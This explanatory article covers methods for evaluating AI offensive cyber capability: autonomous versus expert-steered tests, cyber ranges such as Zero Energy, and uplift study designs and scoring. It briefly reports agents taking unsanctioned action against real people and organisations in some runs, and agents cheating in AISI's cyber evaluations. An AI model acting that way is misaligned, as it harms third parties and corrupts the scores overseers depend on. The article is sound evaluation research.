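# Autonomous and expert-steered tests of AI cyber capability

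## What separates an autonomous test from an expert-steered one?

An AI model's offensive cyber capability is its skill at attacking computer systems by finding and exploiting their weaknesses. AI developers, government institutes and university groups measure it by setting a model to work on practice targets, mainly in one of two modes. In autonomous mode, the model gets a goal, tools and a budget, and no person helps it until the run ends. In expert-steered mode, a skilled security practitioner directs the model during the work, and the testers score the joint result. That result depends partly on the practitioner, even though it can look like a measure of the model alone.

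An invented capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, a type of security puzzle, illustrates the difference. The player gets a folder with a photograph of a lighthouse and a text file containing one line of scrambled letters. The letters are in an old keyword cipher, and the keyword is in the photograph's caption field. Decoding the line reveals the flag, a hidden string that the player submits to prove they solved the puzzle.

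First an agent tries it alone. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it run commands, read the output and continue. This one can run up to 60 commands. It wastes 25 of them searching the photograph's pixels for a hidden message, then tries the simplest ciphers on the text, which also fail. It goes back to the photograph, reads the caption and uses it as a keyword, which produces a line that is half English and half noise. The noise comes from a stray hyphen in the keyword. The agent removes the hyphen and submits the flag at command 41. A checking program accepts the flag, and the run ends.

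A security expert then works with the same model. The model again proposes examining the pixels, but the expert, who has seen many of these puzzles, tells it to look at the caption instead. The model decodes the line, gets the same half-garbled text and reports success. The expert recognizes the mistake, notices the hyphen and gets the flag after six commands.

In the first record, the model picked the leads, ran the commands and caught its own error, and the run ended under a rule the testers had set beforehand. In the second, the expert picked the lead, caught the error and decided when the work was finished, while the model did the decoding. An intervention is any act by a person during a run that changes what the model does next, and the expert made three: a veto, a new lead and a correction. The first record suggests that the model would have found the hyphen by itself in the second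 run, but the second record doesn't show whether it would have, because the expert found it first.

Six commands against 41 looks good for the pair, but it doesn't show what either of them contributed. That takes more runs. Uplift is the result of a person with the model minus the result of a comparable person without it. Gain over the agent is the result of a person with the model minus the result of the same model working alone. If the expert alone solves seven such puzzles out of ten, the model alone eight, and the two together nine, then uplift is two puzzles and the gain over the agent is one. (Real scoring gets messier, since time, cost and partial progress come into it.)

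### The range between the extremes

Plenty of tests fall somewhere between those two runs. What varies is mostly who chooses the next step and who carries it out.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the next step | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistance | The person, after asking the model | The person |
| Model proposes, person runs | The model | The person |
| Approval of each action | The model, subject to the person's veto | The model |
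| Occasional steering | The model, except when the person steps in | The model |
| No help | The model | The model |

In chat assistance, a model answers in text while a person carries out every action. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) examined this with Meta's Llama 3 405b, which served as a "copilot" in a chat window for novice and experienced attackers. It measured uplift, which is whether people got faster or more skilled with the model's help.

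The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a person approve each action in one of the three methods it used to test a staging copy of its own research platform for security mistakes. In that method, described in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, a security researcher drove a coding agent and approved each action before it ran. The researcher also followed the most promising leads by hand while the model kept searching in parallel. This matters for the score because a person who only approves can block the model's work, whereas this researcher added work that the model never did. The model may have contributed very little to a finding from such a session, or nearly everything.

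Occasional steering is so far more a recommendation than a standard test. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting an agent do most of the work by itself while people supply "sparse steering and verification". The proposal is based on a 24-hour university competition in which 41 participants could use a chat assistant. The 2,299 logged messages also show that an arrangement can change during a session. Participants had said they meant to work cooperatively with the assistant, but under time pressure many teams began to hand it whole tasks. The study's design would place those sessions under chat assistance, although the logs show that some of them moved well down the table.

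Other papers divide the range more coarsely. *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie* (2023) distinguishes only an "assistive or autonomous mode". *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) sorts models into augmented assistants, hybrids and autonomous attackers, which work "with minimal human intervention". Minimal intervention can still include a hint. In the lighthouse puzzle, a single hint about the caption would have saved the agent most of its commands, so a test that permits one hint per run can produce a quite different score from one that permits none.

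The most developed scheme comes from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for building tests of how far a model could enable or scale up real offensive operations. As Cyber Security News summarises it, the framework describes a test along three dimensions: the area of attack skill, following MITRE's catalogue of attackers' tactics; the reasoning the task demands, such as planning or adjusting to what the network does; and the use case. The use case can be knowledge assistant, co-orchestration agent or autonomous operator.

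The three use cases describe the model's role in an operation, so a tester still has to state separately how much help a person gave. A knowledge assistant does help a person, but a co-orchestration agent works with a software platform such as Caldera, MITRE's tool for imitating the behaviour of known attackers. An expert might supervise that pairing closely or not at all, so co-orchestration is not a middle level of autonomy and does not imply an expert-steered test. The scenarios do vary in how much the person does. According to SC Media's *Researchers pitch OCCULT for managing AI security threats*, they range from an AI that helps prepare a deception which a human then carries out to attacks that the AI conducts from start to finish.

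The framework's first benchmarks support this. One group of benchmarks used multiple-choice questions about offensive work, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, got more than 90% right. In another, models acted as attackers inside CyberLayer, a simulated computer network. Simulated networks built for practising or testing multi-step attacks are called cyber ranges. The multiple-choice questions are relevant to the knowledge assistant because they measure what the model could tell someone. An uplift study is needed to measure what that person would then manage to do.

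### How the person left the benchmarks

Early tests had to include a person. *PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured how well chatbots could do penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. The models it used produced only text, so a person had to type the commands.

In the conference version, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe how they assembled 13 practice machines and split the work of breaking into them into 182 sub-tasks. A tester with a professional certificate gave the model a description of the target, carried out whatever it recommended, and passed the results back until the model succeeded or got stuck. The tester functioned "purely as an executor" and was forbidden to change a command, even one that was clearly wrong, or to add any comment to the output. Although an expert was present for every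 step, this was in substance an autonomous test, because the design kept the expert from contributing any expertise.

The separation was not perfect. When a model gave instructions for an outdated version of a tool, the testers judged whether the command would once have worked and, if so, adjusted it. They also described graphical results to the model in words and used their own knowledge to operate graphical programs. Fixing an outdated command is a small correction by the definition above, and describing an image requires judgement about what to mention. These interventions are unlikely to explain the broad pattern of results, in which GPT-4 broke into five of the 13 machines and none of the hard ones. They do show how difficult it is to involve skilled testers without their skill affecting the score.

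Deng and colleagues then built a tool, also named PentestGPT, to address the failures they had seen. Models most often failed because they lost track of earlier findings, so the tool kept a written tree of finished and unfinished tasks and used separate model sessions to plan, write commands and condense output. With it, GPT-4 broke into eight machines. The tool also had an "active feedback" function that let the user question and rewrite the plan. A tester who uses that function is steering, so the result also depends on the tester's input, not just on the model and its software.

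Deng and colleagues use the phrase "human in the loop" for two opposite arrangements. They first apply it to a tester who must not contribute their own thinking, and some pages later to a person who supplies expertise "to steer LLMs effectively". Much of the later confusion about the phrase is already present in this paper.

Relaying commands by hand is also slow. To try the tool on fresh material, the researchers made five attempts at each of ten further machines and 21 competition puzzles, a total of 155 sessions designed to have a tester at the keyboard. Once software let models run commands directly, benchmark builders removed the human tester. In the tests that Tang and colleagues survey, an agent works inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and repeats a cycle of planning, acting and observing until it submits a valid flag or runs out of turns or resources. CTFs suit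 this well because a program can check the answer. One collection holds 200 such puzzles and another 100. Tang and colleagues ran 12 combinations of agent software and model on the 17 new puzzles of their competition, and the strongest combination cost $96.32 in model access.

PentestGPT also moved from expert-steered to autonomous. Help Net Security's *PentestGPT* (2026) describes the current version as an agent that drives Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and chooses what to try next with no human in the loop. A result under the name PentestGPT may therefore come from either kind of test, depending on its year.

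### Help before a run and help during it

Human skill can still shape a test before the run starts, even if no one intervenes during it. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Autonomous Adversary*, using an isolated copy of a company-style network. The agent worked fully autonomously in one mode, drew up a plan first in another, and received a plan written by experts in another. No one intervened during any of the runs. The agents completed more of the tasks with the experts' plan but still failed often, largely because of botched commands, trouble with the environment and poor handling of credentials.

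All three modes count as autonomous here because nobody intervened during a run, but they measure different things. An agent given the experts' plan had to show that it could execute a strategy, but didn't have to devise one. A plan also helps less than a steering expert would, because it doesn't change when the network does something unexpected. Most of the failures that Mamun and colleagues list are of that sort, and a steering expert could have caught some of them as they happened.

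Tools are a less visible form of the same help, since somebody decides which programs the agent may call and how much each one does by itself. Mamun and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, MHBench, for a software layer that turns an agent's general intentions into working commands, because it hides how often agents fail at writing raw commands. Tang and colleagues found that agents with fixed sets of tools tended to stop making progress early, while agents with good interactive tools and longer planning did best. With the weaker models, however, the choice of agent software made little difference. An autonomous score therefore reflects the model together with its tools and agent software, and it means little without a description of them.

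A case from outside the laboratory shows how much people can decide before a model runs. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported on LameHug, malicious software that sent task descriptions to a language model and ran the commands it returned. Gianpaolo Russo of MITRE, in an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, pointed out that the human operators had scripted all of the control in advance and left only low-level work to the model. In the PentestGPT experiment, by contrast, the model made the decisions and a person typed. Nobody needed to steer LameHug while it ran, but because people had already made the decisions, it provides very little evidence of what a model could do if left to choose.

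People also work after the run. AISI's quickest method to set up had a model review source code unsupervised. It produced the most reports of serious flaws but also the most noise, and it ended up taking more human time than either of the other methods because AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort the real problems from the harmless ones. This sorting is not an intervention, because the model has already finished. But a count of confirmed flaws, unlike a raw count of reports, includes the engineers' judgement.

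### Who the person is

Many tests use beginners instead of experts, because the worry is often about what a model would do for someone who couldn't otherwise attack anything. Security analysts describe threat actors, meaning any person, group or system that could carry out an attack, by their skill, resources and aims. *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie* puts people who run easily available scripts at the low end of skill. The high end consists of teams with deep expertise, private tools and sometimes zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the maintainer when someone finds or uses them.

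Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that experts mostly want to go faster, while non-experts increasingly rely on models for planning, troubleshooting and coordinating the work. Non-experts therefore ask the model for the kind of help that the expert supplied in the lighthouse puzzle. In Tang and colleagues' logs, skilled players gave the assistant richer technical detail and got more out of it, while less skilled players often repeated vague requests in the hope of a better answer. Some beginners, however, used the assistant to learn what they were missing and solved puzzles that would otherwise have been beyond them. A novice who redirects a model is intervening, but may well be making things worse, so a study of novices with a model can't stand in for an expert-steered test.

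Sometimes the person running the test has little effect on the result. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes giving Claude Code a set of CTFs with simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the agent solved them all. A beginner who types a prompt like that and waits is running an autonomous test, so the relevant score is the one the agent gets on its own.

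Developers' own reports can be hard to place on either count. The common label "expert-led assessment" means only that specialists ran the test, and I would also need to know who they were and what they did. Amazon's evaluation of its Nova Premier model, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), combined automated tests with "expert, human-in-the-loop studies", a phrase that would fit Deng's silent typists as well as a specialist choosing every lead. The automated tests included forty public CTFs, and Amazon counted the share that the model solved in a single response. No person helped, but the model also could not try something, read the result and try again, as the agent in the lighthouse puzzle did over 41 commands.

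## What does a fully autonomous score measure?

An autonomous score measures how often an agent reaches a fixed goal without help, how far it gets, or how fast. It depends heavily on choices testers make beforehand: what counts as success, where the agent starts, what tools and budget it has, and how many attempts it gets. AISI's Zero Energy, a cyber range whose first results came out on 1 December 2026, is a useful example of these choices, partly because AISI has published a fair amount about the test's flaws.

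### Zero Energy, step by step

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps and had help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in reviewing the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection software, which watches individual machines for malicious activity.

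Constantin (2026) explains in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the designers of AISI's earlier ranges planted a weak path in each one. Zero Energy has no planted path. In its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI says it aimed to test whether models can discover and exploit an attack path that nobody planted. This design makes failures ambiguous, because if every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in.

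Each run began on a virtual machine with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with many security tools. The agent could reach the network but had no login credentials. AISI states in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that it gave the agent no internet access in any run. It also disabled the safeguards that limit cyber misuse in the public versions of the models.

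The agent's instructions contained only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. To prove it had done this, the agent had to recover the password hash of the main administrator account there. A hash is a fixed, scrambled form of a password, so a program can compare the agent's answer with the right one, as with the flag in a CTF, and nobody needs to judge how good the attack was.

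The agent worked alone from then on. AISI saw the successful models form hypotheses about the hardened services, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. It had not seen this behavior on any earlier range.

The last step is to repeat the test, because two runs of one model from the same starting point can go quite differently. A single success shows that the model can solve the range, but not how reliably. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

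| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

A model that succeeds in all twelve runs could still have a true success rate as low as about 78%. If the runs are independent and the true rate is *p*, the chance of twelve successes in a row is *p*¹², which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.78. The same calculation gives about 76% for GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes. Even rates this low would be far above GPT-5.6 Sol's result. The successes also show that the network had a way in that Sol didn't find, which removes most of the ambiguity about Sol's failures.

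Both Astra models are at the top of the solve-rate scale, but they differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third of the other model's hours and cost about two-fifths as much. Much of the press coverage led with its fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Those figures are relevant to an attacker who can start several runs and needs only one to finish early, but a typical run took about three times as long.

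Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Instead, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% the first time AISI used it. Any stronger model will also score 100%, so comparisons will have to rely on speed and cost until AISI makes the range harder.

### How far the result carries

Because of an error in the range's router, the agents started closer to the goal than AISI had intended and could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI calls this "assumed compromise", although the agents still had no credentials. The 100% rate therefore applies to an attacker who already has some kind of foothold, and the test did not measure how often the models could have obtained one. AISI plans to test the next version from starting positions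 both outside and inside the network.

I wouldn't discard the result over this error. AISI designed its earlier ranges to begin at initial network access, so the error mostly makes Zero Energy's starting position more like theirs.

Some of the other simplifications probably made the task easier. Endpoint protection was running, but no human or AI security team was watching the network or responding. AISI also turned off some Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which shields stored login secrets, because they worked badly with the range's virtual machines. The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. Other simplifications may have made the task harder. The network was small and tidy, with no real users and none of the neglected old systems that give attackers an opening in many organisations.

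In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautions against reading this result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK enterprise networks on their own.

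AISI nevertheless describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This is reasonable as a claim about what the models can do on this range, because they might have done better with a different setup. According to Help Net Security's account of the technical report, AISI said that better agent software, bigger budgets or a human steering the agent could all improve the results. The same account says AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models could help a human attacker. The test also did not measure how much better the agent would do with a human steering it than alone.

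However, the "floor" does not apply to success against a real company. An active security team could reduce the success rate to well below 100%, and an attacker would also have to get a comparable model without the safeguards. AISI similarly lists the barriers between a controlled evaluation and effective use by an adversary. Constantin reports that AISI still thinks the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its "Critical" cyber threshold.

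### Budgets and partial credit

AISI originally adapted public CTFs for its cyber tests. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that it moved to custom ranges because those puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. One of the ranges that followed, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended corporate network. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete it.

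Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to results AISI published in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it succeeded in two of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Counting only successes would discard most of what happened in the other eight runs, so AISI also reports the average number of steps each model completes at each level of token use. The models kept getting further as their budgets grew, up to the largest tested, 100 million tokens. A claim that a model "completes 16 steps" therefore needs to state the budget. The number of runs also matters. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 fifteen times up to 10 million tokens but only five times up to 100 million.

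On Zero Energy, a lower budget could have reversed the finding. If tokens cost about the same in every run, GPT-6.2 Astra's $50 run used around 22 million. A limit of 10 million would then probably have stopped all twelve runs before they finished, and the model would have scored zero, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, an agent that knew it had a smaller budget might have worked differently. In its work on test-time compute (the computing a model uses during a task), AISI found that raising token limits changes both measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move.

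### Other ways to score an agent alone

Solve rates are hard to compare across tests, because 60% on easy puzzles and 60% on hard ones mean different things. Time horizons try to deal with this by expressing difficulty as the time a human expert would need. Testers estimate that time for each task, run the agent on all of them, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. A common choice for the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

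1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds four times out of five, is then *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*). If *b* is 1 and the 50% horizon is four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour. These hours describe the task. They are not the time the agent takes, and they don't show how long an expert would need with the agent's help.

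In February 2026 AISI estimated that the 80% cyber horizon of leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Its November 2025 estimate was eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the older rate and almost sixfold at the newer one. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a new trend.

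These estimates have become less informative for the most capable models. The two models solve nearly everything in AISI's task set, and a curve fitted almost entirely to successes can't show the task length at which a model starts to fail. The token limit also matters more than it used to, since the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used about 29 times that many tokens. Lyptus Research has also estimated time horizons for offensive cyber tasks, but any comparison with AISI's figures has to account for differences in tasks, human timings and budgets.

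FrontierCyber, a test suite from Irregular, requires an agent to find zero-days in real software and hardware rather than practice targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%, respectively. Neither model solved an Elite challenge.

A success here is easier to interpret than a captured flag, because the flaw is in a product that exists outside the test. The difficulty labels evidently don't match what is difficult for these models, since Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard.

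Evaluators also choose how to score repeated attempts, as Irregular's other suites show. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whole attack sequences, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On a set of 22 narrower challenges, Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 "at least once", which is a more lenient measure. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* in each run will succeed at least once in *k* independent runs with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If GPT-5.5's true rate on The Last Ones is 20%, it has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Which measure is more relevant depends on how much a failed attempt hurts the attacker. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can retry freely, but a failed attempt on a live network may alert the defenders.

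The ARTEMIS trial instead compared AI agents directly with people. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025), ten professionals and several agent systems searched a live university network of about 8,000 machines for flaws. ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, came second overall. It found nine valid flaws, and 82% of its reports were correct. Existing agent systems, including OpenAI's Codex, did worse than most of the professionals, which suggests that the software around the model matters a lot for this kind of work.

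A ranking is easy to understand, and a live network avoids many of the simplifications of a range. But second place depends on who else took part, and ten people is a small field. The professionals also worked without ARTEMIS, so the trial doesn't show what they would have found with its help.

### Why evaluators favour this mode

The best argument for autonomous testing is probably that it is repeatable. Testers can start every run from the same state with the same instructions, and the agent remembers nothing from earlier runs. An expert who has already steered an agent through a range knows the solution, so a second attempt no longer measures the same thing. Agents can also work in parallel. AISI's twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November, must have overlapped, because their combined length exceeded four days. A comparable set of expert-steered runs would need about a dozen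 similarly skilled experts who had never seen the range.

Cost supports the same conclusion. Twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs cost roughly $2,000 in model use at the median price. Other models can be far cheaper. The Decoder puts the cost of a 100-million-token range test at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and, among open-weight models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures exclude the cost of creating the test itself, and Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. But testers can reuse a range for as long as it still distinguishes between models.

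Models are also easier to compare when no person steers them. An expert who has spent months with one developer's models may steer those better than a rival's, so the scores could differ even if the models were equally capable. AISI ran agents without human steering and estimated that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The comparison is still imperfect, since AISI did not tune the tests for the open models and says its estimate of their performance may be slightly low.

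Finally, autonomous runs give direct evidence about what an agent might do with no operator. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge. An expert-steered test would give much weaker evidence about such behaviour, because the expert would probably stop it.

Automatic scoring still requires human judgement. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A program that checks a string will accept the right one however the agent obtained it, so someone has to examine the records of the runs before treating the score as a measure of skill.

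### What the score leaves out

The most obvious thing a fully autonomous score leaves out is the user's skill. On Zero Energy, an expert steering the Astra models could not have raised their solve rate, which was already at its maximum, but might have shortened the 15 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol had much more room to improve. A good lead where its runs stalled might have turned some of them into successes, or might have made no difference because the model couldn't have carried out the next step. Its row of zeros is consistent with both possibilities. OpenAI's expert-led tests of Astra address this question more directly because specialists worked with the model.

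A fully autonomous score also omits partial progress, and step counts like those for The Last Ones only partly fix this. They treat all steps as equal, but the value of an unfinished attack depends on which steps remain and who is there to finish them. If an agent completes 28 of 32 steps, the last four could be routine for an expert or the hardest part of the attack. Steps are difficult even to count in Zero Energy, which has no planted route and therefore no fixed list of steps. Testers could still record milestones, such as control of each section of the network, but an agent might find a route that skips some of them.

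An autonomous score also leaves out the time an expert saves or loses by using the agent's work on tasks it fails. Suppose a task takes an expert 20 hours alone. The agent does the equivalent of the first 12 hours' work and then gets stuck, so it scores zero. The expert spends two hours reading its record and eight hours finishing the job, for a total of ten. If the record instead contained a convincing mistake, the agent would still score zero, but the expert might lose five hours to the mistake and then do the whole task from the start, for a total of 25.

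## How can the joint work of an expert and a model be scored?

An expert who saves ten hours with an agent's notes, or loses five to a mistake in them, affects a score only if testers measure the two working together. The usual joint score is a success rate, and it means little without two others. Let *H* be the share of tasks that people solve alone, *A* the share that the agent solves alone, and *T* the share that people solve together with the model, all on the same tasks with the same time limit. Then:

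- uplift = *T* − *H*
- gain over the agent = *T* − *A*
- gain over the better of the two = *T* − max(*H*, *A*), where max(*H*, *A*) is the larger of *H* and *A*

| *H* | *A* | *T* | Uplift | Gain over the agent | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 60% | +30 points | +20 points | +20 points |
| 30% | 40% | 35% | +5 points | −5 points | −5 points |
| 50% | 40% | 45% | −5 points | +5 points | −5 points |

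With *T* at 60%, the pair beats both the person and the agent working alone. With *T* at 35%, the pair does slightly better than the person alone, but the agent would have solved more tasks by itself. A study that measured only *H* and *T* would report this second result as a small success. In the bottom row, the expert is stronger, and the pair beats the agent but does worse than the expert would have alone.

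Even a score of 60% may reflect very little teamwork. If the person and the agent each tried every task separately, and their successes were independent, at least one of them would solve 58% of the tasks (1 − 0.7 × 0.6). The true figure could range from 40%, if the agent solves everything the person solves, to 70%, if they never solve the same task. Tang and colleagues found that some challenges were hard for people but not for agents, and vice versa, so the overlap can be far from complete. Testers who keep task-by-task results can calculate the share solved by at least one of the two directly. Comparing the team's score with that share is a demanding test, but a fair one if the expert would otherwise have spent the whole session steering.

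Most research on people working with AI never measures *A*. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, covering many kinds of work. It calls uplift "augmentation" and the gain over the better of the person and the AI "synergy". On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread), but 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Only 171 of the comparisons could be used for the second result, because the other experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) had found the same pattern in 370 comparisons, mostly with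 older kinds of AI.

Small studies also underestimate, on average, the pair's gain over the better of the two. If the person and the agent each truly solve 40% of tasks, and each makes 25 attempts, the higher of their two measured rates will average about 45.5%. A pair that also solves 40% would therefore appear to do worse than the better of the two working alone.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) objects that the word "uplift" implies improvement, and notes that OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, with no person involved. Uplift as defined here can be negative.

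### Study designs

The cleanest way to estimate uplift is to assign participants at random to work with or without the model. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 157 people. Random assignment means that the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance. The design shows the gain over the agent alone only if testers also run the agent on the same tasks.

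Testers must also decide what "without the model" means. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Some of those studies gave the comparison group only basic internet search, while others gave it different software or access to human experts. The same model's uplift will look smaller against a well-equipped comparison group.

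The model's measured benefit will also look smaller if people in the comparison group secretly use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a laboratory trial that tried to prevent this by restricting participants to supplied laptops and blocking their messaging tools. The model can also change during a study. One of Paskov's interviewees, who was preparing a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model began refusing many more requests after an update. Testers need a version of the model that stays fixed throughout the study, because random assignment can't correct for such changes.

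In a crossover study, each participant works with the model on one task and without it on another, so differences in skill between participants largely cancel out. If *ρ* is the correlation between participants' results on the two tasks, a crossover study needs about (1 − *ρ*)/2 times as many people as a study with two separate groups. With a correlation of 0.5, it needs about a quarter as many.

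People learn between tasks, which complicates comparing their work with and without a model. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* tested 31 offensive security experts and 31 non-experts from Meta's staff in two stages. Everyone worked with only the internet in the first stage and got the model in the second, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains. Practice could therefore have looked like uplift, while tiredness or a slightly harder second challenge could have hidden real uplift. Meta found no significant uplift for either group, so practice evidently didn't create a large effect, but the design can't rule out a small one.

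Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Decompiling the Synergy*. They had 24 experts and 24 novices work out what two unfamiliar programs did, and randomly chose which one each person would analyse with a model's help. Getting used to the study's software should therefore have affected results with and without the model about equally. They also made the two programs very different, so that solving one would reveal little about the other. Participants could still learn a technique from the model and use it later without the model.

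People may also refuse to work without AI. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, let experienced software developers choose their own tasks for a trial, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. METR thinks this probably made AI look less useful than it was. Testers of cyber skills can avoid part of the problem by setting the tasks themselves, although enthusiastic AI users may still decline to take part.

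Graded hints measure only how much help the agent needs. Testers write a series of hints in advance, from vague to specific, and release the next one whenever the agent meets a fixed criterion for being stuck. For the lighthouse puzzle, they might first tell the agent to look at the photograph again, then to read its caption, and finally to remove the hyphen from the keyword. An agent that needs only the vaguest hint is closer to solving the puzzle alone than one that needs all three. The series is the same for every model, which makes comparisons fair. But the testers know the solution when they write the hints, so the results show what the agent can do with the right advice, not how often an expert new to the task would give it.

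In expert-led exploration, specialists work with a model to see what they can achieve, with no comparison group. If they break into a difficult target, that proves they can do it together, but not that either needed the other. Adding an improvised comparison rarely helps much. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one novice, who used an agent tool on a rebuilt version of a competition's challenges, with 29 people who had entered the competition the year before. Any difference in scores could come from the tool, the rebuilt challenges or that particular novice.

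There is still a reasonable case for small studies like these. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, matters less when the purpose is to describe how people work with AI. Watching five experts closely might well reveal a way of steering that nobody had thought to test, though it would give almost no idea of how large the average uplift is.

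### Hints in the Bandit study

Bakker and Hastings (2025), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, show how easily a joint result can be mistaken for an autonomous one. They connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Bandit, a security game for beginners. Of the game's 33 levels, 25 were compatible with the connecting software. GPT-4o solved 18 of those 25 (72%) unaided, and two more after Bakker and Hastings added a hint to the instructions. Their headline success rate of 80% counts all 20.

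On both hinted levels, GPT-4o had found the right folder but couldn't tell which file mattered, and it kept repeating the same commands. The hint gave it a number that appeared in the file's name. A human player could have worked out that number from the level number, which the software never gave GPT-4o. So the hint partly made up for a gap in the instructions, and 72% may slightly understate the model's ability. But 80% is not an autonomous score, because the hint came from someone who knew the answer and had watched the model fail.

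Bakker and Hastings also gave GPT-4o extra help on levels 20 and 23, but it still failed and didn't seem able to work out what those levels required. On level 12, its commands were close to correct. It failed because the software started a new session for every command, so the model kept losing its place among the files. Better software might have fixed that without human help.

A clearer report would list 18 levels solved unaided, two solved with one hint each, and five not solved, two of them despite help. Each of the 25 levels is worth four percentage points, so the two solved with hints account for the entire difference between 72% and 80%.

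### What to record besides success

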